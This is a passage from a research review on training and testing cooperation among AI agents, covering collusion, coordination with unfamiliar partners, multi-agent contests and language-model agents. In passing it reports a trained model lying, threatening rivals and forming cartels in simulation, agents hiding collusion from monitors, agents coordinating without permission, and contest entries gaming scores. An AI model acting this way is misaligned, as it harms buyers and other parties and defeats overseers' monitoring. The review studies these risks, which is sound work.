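Who controls the agents determines which of these remedies are available. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that controls the whole system can impose a shield or a checked protocol on all its agents. In an open environment, an organisation can limit requests to its own service, but it cannot make another party's agent wait its turn.

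### Can training for cooperation encourage collusion?

The methods that help agents escape a prisoner's dilemma work the same way for partners in a useful project and rivals in a market. Two sellers playing Tit-for-Tat, for example, match each other's prices. A model trained to reciprocate, or to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, would learn to keep prices high if the training game used the sellers' payoffs and left out the buyers.

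In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that each way of training agents together creates its own risk. Developers train some models as subagents that carry out tasks for a lead agent. This rewards deference, and an agent that readily drops its own task for one set by a group is easier to draw into collusion. Limits on message length add to the risk because they reward short forms of communication that people may find harder to read.

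Rewarding agents for their individual contributions doesn't avoid the problem. If the reward depends on how an agent compares with its teammates, it can gain by claiming credit for their work or by hiding its own so that they cannot copy it. Competitive training can also teach agents to exploit others. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated market. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. The cartels show that competitive training can produce collusion, since a seller pursuing only profit may earn the most by not competing.

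Anderson bases part of the argument on a few recent incidents in which agents coordinated without permission, so the role of training in them remains uncertain. It is easier to establish that agents have an incentive to hide collusion when it earns a high reward and the monitor penalises only visible collusion.

Including buyers' losses in the reward would remove that incentive. Suppose buyers lose 3 points when both sellers in the common example charge the high price. Subtracting that loss from the sellers' 4 points leaves a total of 1, less than the 2 points from competition, so the new reward favours the low price. A designer can make this change in a simulation, where the buyers' losses are known, but in a real market someone first has to work out what the competitive price would have been.

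## Does learned cooperation hold with unfamiliar partners?

Most of the agents described so far were tested with their training partners or with copies of themselves. Deployed agents will also meet people and agents built by other companies, often for the first time. Selfishness is part of the difficulty. In CoopEval, a record of past behaviour did little to support cooperation when partners changed every round. But even agents with identical interests can fail to cooperate with a stranger if the two have learned different conventions.

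### How private conventions form

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner keeps left with probability q, the slope of the robot's payoff with respect to its own probability of keeping left is 2q − 1. Two robots that start at 0.6 therefore learn to keep left, and two that start at 0.4 learn to keep right. Both pairs end with a perfect score of 1, but whenever a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other in the corridor, they score 0.

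Larger tasks need many such conventions. If ten independent choices must all match, two separately trained agents succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, even though each always succeeded in training.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange hints. They trained 12 agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

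Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a new partner without practicing together first. Agents that lack it also do badly with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

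### Other-Play: removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Swapping left and right in the corridor is one. The agent learns the policy that maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random in each game. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label fails in this training because the partner's labels keep changing.

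For example, suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine because it is worth more. But if the nine levers are randomly relabelled for each player, two such agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one worth 0.9, so players who both choose it always match and score 0.9.

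In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player. They also tested an extra training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable.

| Training | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

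Scores with themselves hardly differ, so they reveal nothing about how the agents do with strangers.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its success with such similar partners was a poor predictor of its success with people.

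Other-Play requires a designer to list the symmetries, and it doesn't prevent every convention that an unfamiliar partner would misunderstand. One Hanabi agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) also showed that the method can fail to choose between equally good but incompatible solutions. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they choose the same lever. One lever gives a reward of 0.9, and two identical levers give 1.8 each. Agents that choose at random between the identical levers match half the time, so they also average 0.9. One agent may learn to use the single lever and another to use the pair, and together they score nothing. A tie-breaking rule would solve this, but the designers would have to agree on it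 in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the partners instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save a copy of each at the start, halfway to its final score, and at the end.
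2. Train a new agent with all 96 copies, whose policies no longer change.

The partners develop different conventions because they are trained separately, and the early copies represent less skilled players. The new agent has to adapt to its partners because they will not adapt to it. Weis and colleagues' agents, described earlier, needed a varied pool for a similar reason.

In Overcooked, the new agent and a model of a human player together delivered 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 when the agent had trained without the early copies. When its partner had learned nothing, leaving the early copies out of training reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0.

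In a study with 114 people, teams scored higher with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred it as a partner. It moved around them more easily and used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

But all 32 partners pursued the same reward, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. Every partner in the pool has learned to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them spoils the person's plan. Training partners separately may also miss some conventions. The method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) searches for these by training new partners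 that score badly with the partners already found.

### Training in many environments

Training with many partners does not prepare an agent for a new environment. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents through self-play with a single partner while varying the environment.

Their simplest game has two agents and two green squares. The agents earn a reward while they stand on different green squares and receive a small penalty for each step. Self-play agents trained with fixed positions learn a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and fail with a partner that learned the opposite. Fictitious Co-Play agents coped better with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with random positions handled both changes, scoring 0.931 with new partners on a new layout, against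 0.955 for perfect play. This is probably because "go up" stops working when the squares move, so an agent has to take account of where its partner is heading.

Jha and colleagues randomly generated kitchens for the game Overcooked and trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, the leading method for a single kitchen, scored zero. Agents trained across multiple kitchens could work together in the new ones.

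Results with human partners were more mixed. Eighty people played in two kitchens where the other agents had trained but the cross-environment agents had not. The cross-environment agents outscored Fictitious Co-Play but scored lower than E3T. Participants still rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptive and least frustrating partners, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes lost points by adapting to a person's poor strategy. Extra training in one kitchen raised scores there but lowered them in new kitchens.

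### Melting Pot: a test with strangers

All of these methods are for teams with a shared goal. In a mixed-motive game, an unfamiliar partner may also be selfish. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a standard test that covers both kinds of game. It works as follows:

1. **Training.** Researchers get unlimited access to a game, such as Cleanup, and may train a group of agents on it in any way they like.
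2. **Background agents.** The test's designers separately train other agents to behave in particular ways. One, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The researchers' agents never meet these agents in training.
3. **Mixing.** The designers fix the policies of the agents under test and place them in games with background agents. In resident mode the agents under test are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
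4. **Scoring.** The score is the average reward of the agents under test. Background agents' rewards do not count.
5. **Scaling.** The designers convert scores to a range from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test.

The two modes matter because a developer cannot know how common its agents will be. A maker of self-driving cars, for instance, may have made only a few of the cars on the road one year and most of them later. The test also draws agents from the group at random, so the group cannot succeed by always giving the same agent the same job.

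Whether shared or selfish rewards worked better with unfamiliar partners depended on the game. In the Stag Hunt and another coordination game, two kinds of agent trained on the group's reward did about as well in training as their selfish versions. But with unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of agents acting at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, only agents trained on the group's reward did clearly better than random.

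### How entrants gamed the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used four of the games. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 hidden ones. Eight teams beat the best earlier method.

The winner followed hand-written rules for each game instead of a learned policy, and used those rules to distinguish its own group from the background agents. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, and the winner was among the weakest of eight analysed teams in the prisoner's dilemma.

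Many high-scoring agents also did little for the unfamiliar background agents they met. In one recording of a territory game, two teammates eliminated the only background agent and then divided the land. If the land were worth 12 points, each teammate would get 6 this way, compared with 4 if all three agents shared it equally. Their scores would rise by half, but the group's total would stay the same. The scoring rule rewarded this behavior because it did not include the background agent's loss.

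Trivedi and colleagues found this problem especially severe among hand-written policies. They concluded that future contests should rank teams game by game and measure how well background agents do. They also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. If so, the scores overstate how well the entrants would do with truly unfamiliar partners.

### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

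The following year's contest moved from grid worlds to conversation. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of scenario:

- **Reality show:** contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.
- **Pub coordination:** friends with different tastes try to meet at the same pub, which may unexpectedly close.
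- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over prices.
- **Labour action:** workers gain higher wages if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking.
- **State formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their promises.

A program called the game master sent the agents their observations, determined the results of their actions, and calculated scores. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams could not win by paying for a stronger one. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory, calculations and prompts.

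Twenty-five teams submitted agents. As in Melting Pot, the agents faced hidden scenarios as residents and as visitors, and some of the background agents were uncooperative. The organisers ranked entrants by Elo, a rating system from chess, because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. The best agents then played scenarios with one another. The same three agents ranked highest under every method the organisers tried.

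The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and most of the others did about as well or worse. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents also lost track of their goals or did not follow the strategy in their own code.

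Several entrants reported much higher scores in development than in the final test, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. The results are also weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and some failures came from its inability to produce relevant text.

### OpenSocialJax: unfamiliar rules as well as partners

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that includes recent models and hides some of the rules. Five agents play the same game for five trials of up to 400 steps. They cannot talk, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next.

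OpenCleanup is a version of Cleanup in which agents must discover which tools remove which waste. Each of seven cleaning effects belongs to a different one of 16 ordered pairs of tools, which allows 16 × 15 × … × 10, or about 58 million, sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, the value and regrowth of an apple depend in hidden ways on its colour and ripeness.

When five copies of one model played together, almost every model did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first. But learning the rules did not preserve cooperation. In nearly every team, most of the cleaning fell to fewer agents as the trials went on. This can be an efficient division of labour, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and rewards high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

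In OpenHarvest, every team used up the apples before the trial ended. Opus 5.5 teams made the apples last longest. Although all the agents on these teams were copies of the same model, from the third trial they mostly concluded in their notes that restraint was not worthwhile because the others took the apples anyway.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one game. In OpenCleanup, Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of its partners almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Opus 5.5's own, but Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Opus 5.5 stopped holding back, writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the apples ran out as quickly as in the weaker models' teams.

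The games differ in how much one agent can do alone. In the river-cleaning game, one agent can keep the river clean for everyone, but in the harvesting game, four greedy agents can strip the orchard whatever the fifth does. A model's score with copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in a mixed group. The evidence is still limited, because each model played only three of the millions of possible configurations per game.

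### What can these tests show about deployed agents?

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a simple defector can exploit an agent, a real partner could too. Passing is evidence only about partners and situations like those in the test. Even if an agent passed all 14 of Concordia's hidden scenarios, and these were a random sample of the situations it would meet, its true failure rate could still be about one in five.

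Designers also choose the background agents, so the sample is not random. In most of these tests, the background agents do not study the newcomer to find its weaknesses, the way a real adversary might. Success in one game may also not carry over to others. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for game-playing agents in general, good results on unseen levels do not establish that a policy will transfer to a different game.

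These tests are more useful for comparing agents before deployment. A developer can run the same agent as resident and as visitor, record the rewards of every partner it meets, and look for cases where it raises its own reward by lowering an unfamiliar partner's.

### Are simple games still useful as safety tests?

Some researchers in cooperative AI argue that further studies of the prisoner's dilemma will do little for safety, partly because the game is too simple to predict behaviour in complicated settings. Models also react to changes in wording that leave the payoffs unchanged, and their training data probably includes discussions of the game. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A model that is bad at pursuing its own goals may also cooperate by accident, and developers could mistake this for a safe disposition that will last as models improve.

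More realistic simulations do not fully solve the problem, because they make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. These researchers propose studying individual properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so is against its interest, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it helps enforce norms. This requires two kinds of experiment. One changes a property and measures the effect on a group, as Piatti and colleagues did when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The other uses many different tasks to measure how strongly a given model has the property. Researchers would then use full simulations to check predictions.

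Simple games are useful because researchers can calculate the best action and change one thing at a time. This allowed Huynh and colleagues to recognise contributions as a habit, and Pal and colleagues to identify one added sentence as the cause of a switch to defection. Either effect would be hard to isolate in a long negotiation. Much of the evidence that models are sensitive to wording also comes from simple games. Researchers can reduce the role of memorised answers by changing the payoffs and labels, though a model may still recognise the structure.

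The two positions are fairly close, since a simple game can measure a single property well, though that measurement may not predict behaviour in a group. Claude Fable 5, for example, readily protected a scripted partner in Malenfant's experiment but seldom did so in the full game. A stronger test of the proposal would measure several models' restraint and exploitability in simple games, predict from these how the models will do in a mixed group like the one in OpenSocialJax, and then run that group to check the predictions.

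## What stands in the way of using these methods on language-model agents?

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far for small networks that learn a game from scratch. In 2024, a group reviewing open problems in the safety of language models doubted that the results would carry over to language-model agents. They named four differences between the two kinds of agent, and each could make an assumption behind the older methods false.

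| | MARL agent | Language-model agent | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Explicit reward | Implicit in training and prompt | Changing the reward changes the behaviour |
| **Size** | Small or medium | Very large | Agents can play a huge number of practice games |
| **Main training** | Reinforcement learning | Self-supervised (predicting text) | Behaviour comes from the game's own rewards |
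| **Human-made data** | Small share | Large share | Agents respond to payoffs, without human habits and biases |

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The designer of a MARL agent knows its objective because they wrote its reward. Fines, gifts and inequity penalties work by changing that reward. A deployed language model gets no such reward, but if it has stable preferences, perhaps others could influence it by offering it something it prefers.

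Language models make consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models contradict themselves less often than smaller ones when choosing between pairs of outcomes, and that a single utility function describes their choices better. The paper presents these preferences as a value system that guides the models' actions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences act as incentives. They first ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in a particular country or adopting a particular policy, by how much each of seven models preferred them. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged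 pairs of entries without seeing this promise.

| Entry with | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, but offering them an outcome they preferred made no measurable difference. A company that wants to influence another company's agent therefore can't rely on the agent's preferences. Any payment it offers has to count towards the goal in the agent's prompt, as the points in CoopEval's contracts did.

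A prompt can thus supply the missing objective, so this obstacle is smaller than it looked in 2024, but it remains. Users seldom say how much profit they would give up to keep a good supplier, and models do not always pursue the goal they are given. In Malenfant's experiment, for example, Claude Fable 5 protected a scripted partner even though this left it worse off.

### Habits learned from text

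A MARL agent usually starts out acting almost at random, so its eventual behaviour comes from the game. A language model starts with habits from human writing and later training. A payoff table can show where further learning would lead, but not how the model will behave before that learning.

This difference shrinks once reinforcement learning starts. When Piche and colleagues trained models on their own individual rewards, the models became selfish, just as small networks do. Reinforcement learning has also become central to the later stages of language-model training, so the contrast between the two training regimes is weaker than it was in 2024. Most models still lack training with other agents.

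Training on human data still sets language models apart from the small networks in the earlier experiments. It hinders by leaving models with habits that don't respond to the payoffs, like the fixed contributions that Huynh and colleagues measured. It helps by letting a model follow a rule it has never practised, which none of the small networks could do.

### What it costs to train several agents

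Model size matters most for methods that need many practice games. In a grid game, a small network chooses a move with one quick calculation. A language model may write a long passage before it acts, and each new word requires a pass through the whole network.

Piche and colleagues report that a training run on one H100 data-centre processor took about 6 hours in the prisoner's dilemma, 12 in Split No-Comm and 48 in Trust-and-Split. Eight runs of Trust-and-Split therefore used about 384 processor-hours. Ordinary training took as long as Advantage Alignment, so the shaping added almost no training time. Training against GPT-5 nano also cost about $300 in fees, which is one reason they did it only once. They gave Trust-and-Split only one kind of item because training on longer negotiations would have been too expensive.

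Shaping took a lot of computation in older methods. LOLA's update uses a mixed second derivative for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Computing all of these for two models with 7 billion parameters each would produce 4.9 × 10¹⁹ numbers. M-FOS and its successor avoid these derivatives, but Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the two-level and recurrent designs of these methods do not suit language models either. Advantage Alignment avoids all of these problems.

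**Low-rank adapters** reduce the number of parameters to train. Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights, or 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 leaves these unchanged and adds the product of a 4,000 × 32 table and a 32 × 4,000 table, so training adjusts only 256,000 numbers. Several agents can share the original weights, which take up 14 gigabytes in a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes each. But the full model still has to produce every word, so adapters do little to speed up play. They also wouldn't make LOLA practical, because with 50 million adapter parameters per agent it would still involve 2.5 × 10¹⁵ second derivatives.

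**Group baselines** reduce the number of games needed by comparing games that start from the same random seed. For eight ten-round games, this comparison requires no extra play, while estimating the value of each position by playing eight continuations from every round of every game would add 640 continuations. The comparison becomes less precise as play goes on, because by the fifth round each game has its own history of kept and broken promises. It also requires a simulator that can repeat the same starting conditions, which is impossible in a live marketplace.

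Groups that use different models also need more memory. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts all the models on one pool of processors, loading each when needed and unloading it afterwards. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on a single processor by using a model with 2 billion parameters, adapters of rank 2 and one-token actions. These choices made training practical but removed the conversation, which is much of what distinguishes language-model agents from other agents.

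Training a group of agents together may not be worth the resources it takes. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three kinds of team on maths and coding problems, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They compared each team with a model that had trained alone and then filled every role in the same team design. The model trained alone did as well as the team or better in two of the three designs, one where agents vote on an answer and one where a lead agent directs workers.

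Joint training outperformed single-model training only in the third design, where an evaluator can send an answer back for revision, and only when each role had its own adapter. At 1.7 billion parameters, this team solved 57.6% of the maths problems, compared with 49.9% for one answer from the model trained alone. The evaluator had learned to send back answers that the length limit had cut off. At the two larger model sizes, letting the single model write longer answers removed most of the team's advantage.

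Model size therefore no longer prevents researchers from training small groups of small models. But few organisations can yet afford to repeat such experiments with the largest models, over long conversations and with enough runs to trust the result.

### Credit over long stretches of text

Even with enough computing power, a single score for a long job gives each agent little to learn from. In Kimi K2.5, a lead agent directs a team of helpers, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports runs of up to 1,500 steps. Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the lead agent and froze the helpers, partly because it was unclear which agents deserved credit for a result. But frozen helpers cannot adapt to how the lead agent assigns work.

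*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains both roles using a judge that assesses what each helper's report contributed. Helpful reports receive positive credit, while helpers whose contribution is uncertain still learn from the team's final result. Training uses a reference answer, so the method suits questions with known answers.

Training can also assign credit wrongly when agents have different roles. Suppose a team succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task. A repair agent acts once in each of the four attempts that run into trouble, and two of those four succeed. Training commonly subtracts the team's average score, here 0.8, from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.4. The repair agent then gets +0.5 for a success and −2 for a failure, so on average it loses credit for working on difficult cases. If training instead uses the repair agent's own average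 and standard deviation, both 0.5, the agent gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

Feng and colleagues proved that using the team's average can make training unstable. Giving each agent its own average improved accuracy by 5.6% in maths and 15.2% in search. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't show which agents contributed to the result, because all the agents in an attempt still receive the same reward.

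Message length can also distort training. Zeng and colleagues found that when all roles shared one set of weights, roles with short outputs, such as an evaluator giving a verdict, had too much influence on each update. As a result, the agents that wrote long solutions learned slowly.

### Sensitivity to format

A small network receives the same numbers whatever the designer calls the game, but Piche and colleagues found that their language models' behaviour could depend on the format in which the prompt asked for an action. In failed runs, the models also stopped following format instructions, which forced repeated attempts and left time for fewer updates.

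Researchers can use one prompt format throughout, as Piche and colleagues did. That is reasonable for a system with one owner, but another company's agent will have its own prompt. A proof about payoffs doesn't show that a mechanism will still work when the prompt is reworded, so designers have to test it with several wordings.

### When the partner belongs to someone else

Many of the older methods assume that the designer has access to every agent's internal information. LOLA needs the partner's learning rule, inequity aversion needs every agent's rewards, and Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training. A company can provide this information for copies of its own agent in a simulation, but it has no access to the weights, prompt or user's wishes of a competitor's agent.

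Once trained, an Advantage Alignment agent no longer needs its partner's rewards, so its developer can train it in simulation and then deploy it with new partners. The difficulty is then generalisation, because agents often do worse with unfamiliar partners. Repeated interaction and contracts require less information about the partner, because they depend on its actions rather than its rewards.

**Identity.** Reputation systems have to handle agents that change as well as agents that discard their names. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A change to any of these could make an agent's old record unreliable. Attaching the record to the owner would be safer, since owners are harder to replace than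 agents and can be held liable.

Messages between agents, like those in Trust-and-Split, are usually not binding. A deployed agent may also lack the authority to make a promise. If a purchasing agent promises next year's order in return for a discount today, the seller has little reason to rely on that promise unless the agent's owner has authorised it and someone can enforce it.

Some conflict between agents is part of representing people properly, and training should not remove it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for an item that costs the seller $60. The two gain $40 in total at any price in between, so a buyer's agent trained to maximise the joint gain has no reason to prefer $65 to $95, but the buyer does. Training should aim to avoid losses for both sides, such as a failed sale or an endless negotiation.

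Tewolde and colleagues add that moral prompts and moral fine-tuning work only if users or model providers choose to apply them. This obstacle was not on the 2024 list, and better training algorithms cannot remove it.

### Are these systems multi-agent at all?

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that many language-model teams lack the features that multi-agent systems researchers take for granted. If a program calls three copies of a model and takes a majority vote, no copy decides whom to deal with or when to act. The system only combines their answers, so theories of negotiation are of little use for it.

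They make three main criticisms:

- **Autonomy.** Developers train models to answer users, not to deal with other agents. Prompts and fixed workflows then assign the roles.
- **Environment.** In about 110 papers on tests and evaluations, most environments consisted of text and changed in discrete, supposedly predictable steps. Language models can give different answers to the same input even when set to avoid randomness, so a system that contains them is never fully predictable.
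- **Communication.** Agents mostly take turns or work in parallel, when they should be able to act and receive messages at any time. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that dealt with this explicitly. Agents also talk in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and expensive to process.

They recommend training models to cooperate and compete, using structured message formats from older research on multi-agent systems, and building software in which agents act independently by default. These formats label a message such as "a car is coming" as information, a warning or an order.

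La Malfa and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that a central program and a fixed workflow are enough for most practical tasks. Such a program can also be safer, because an engineer can rule out deadlocks before the system runs.

Later systems combine the two approaches. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), research agents run at the same time, return to a pool after each task and may then review one another's work. The surrounding software changes their roles and tools, caps their resources and can block their calls. A task can end for four reasons, and the model controls only one of them. The criticism that agents do not act simultaneously was fair in 2025 but no longer applies to systems like this one, although their autonomy is still deliberately limited.

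A team may also be unnecessary. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that adding parallel helpers raised scores slightly, at several times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with helpers. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 points.

Scripted coordination is therefore a sensible default for an organisation that controls every agent. It does not help when a buyer's agent deals with a seller's, because neither company will let the other write the script. The older research on independent agents matters most in such cases.

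### Rules that agents can read

Language-model agents also have an advantage over MARL agents in that they can read a new contract and act on it immediately. Christoffersen and colleagues had to train their networks under randomly drawn contracts before the agents could judge a contract's value. Tewolde and colleagues note that a network built for one mechanism has no obvious equivalent under another, whereas the same six language models could play under all four mechanisms in CoopEval without retraining.

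This makes mediators and contracts easier to transfer than altered rewards and opponent shaping, which need access to training. They need only a clear description and someone to carry them out. A description can still mislead a model, and a model may not follow a rule it understands. Even so, researchers can now test a mechanism on language models with a prompt instead of a new training run.

### Cooperation between similar agents

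Many deployed agents will run on the same few models. This raises the risk of correlated failure, but it may also help them cooperate. If two agents nearly always make the same choice, then when one defects, the other probably will too, which can give each a reason to cooperate.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) turned this idea into a game in which each agent sees only a number that measures how different the two policies are. Suppose each owner in the common example sets a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

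If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 2 points. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.8. The gap is then 0.2, so that owner's agent cooperates 60% of the time and the other agent 80%. The owner's expected payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2, the same as before. The owner gains nothing by having its agent defect more often, because the other agent then defects more often too. If cooperating gave the other agent 3 points instead of 2, lowering the threshold would reduce the owner's payoff.

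The paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and randomly initialized networks usually ended there. Networks reached partial cooperation only after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

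Kundu and colleagues tested the idea on nine language models by telling them how similar they were to their partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. To see when cooperation pays, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability b, and otherwise keeps to its original plan. If the plan was to cooperate, switching to defection yields

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than the 2 points from cooperating whenever b exceeds one half.

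This reasoning is controversial. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory considers only the choice's effects. Since the choice does not change the partner's move, the theory recommends defecting even against a perfect copy.

Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Similarity increased cooperation much less when there were more than two players.

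A bigger problem is that some models acted on meaningless scores. When told that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated it as noise. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. People can make a similar mistake. In one experiment, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to standard tests. Mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The average payoff was 1.73 with scores from moral questions and 1.02 with scores from very hard exam questions, on which the models' answers differed widely. It rose to 1.62 when the models instead judged their own similarity from a partner's exam answers and explanations. They judged themselves to be more alike than their answers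 were. A selfish agent might exploit this by imitating how its partner explains its answers, so an independent evaluator would have to supply the scores.

### What each method requires

The table gives the strongest or most informative test for each family of methods. CoopEval scores run from 0, when all agents defect, to 1, when all cooperate.

| Method family | What it requires | Who could supply it | Strongest language-model test so far |
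|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards | Access to training and a value for each outcome | Model developer, or a company that owns all the agents | Near-maximum joint score between copies, but selfish partners exploited them (Piche and colleagues) |
| Opponent shaping | Many practice games and the partner's payoffs during training | Developer, using simulated partners | Six of eight runs reached cooperation in Trust-and-Split (Piche and colleagues) |
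| Repetition and reputation | Lasting identities, visible records and a good chance of future dealings | Marketplace or shared registry | CoopEval: 0.59 for repetition, 0.32 for the better form of reputation (Tewolde and colleagues) |
| Mediators and contracts | A trusted third party, proof of what agents did and enforced payments | Marketplace, payment service or court | CoopEval: 0.70 for mediators, 0.80 for contracts (Tewolde and colleagues) |
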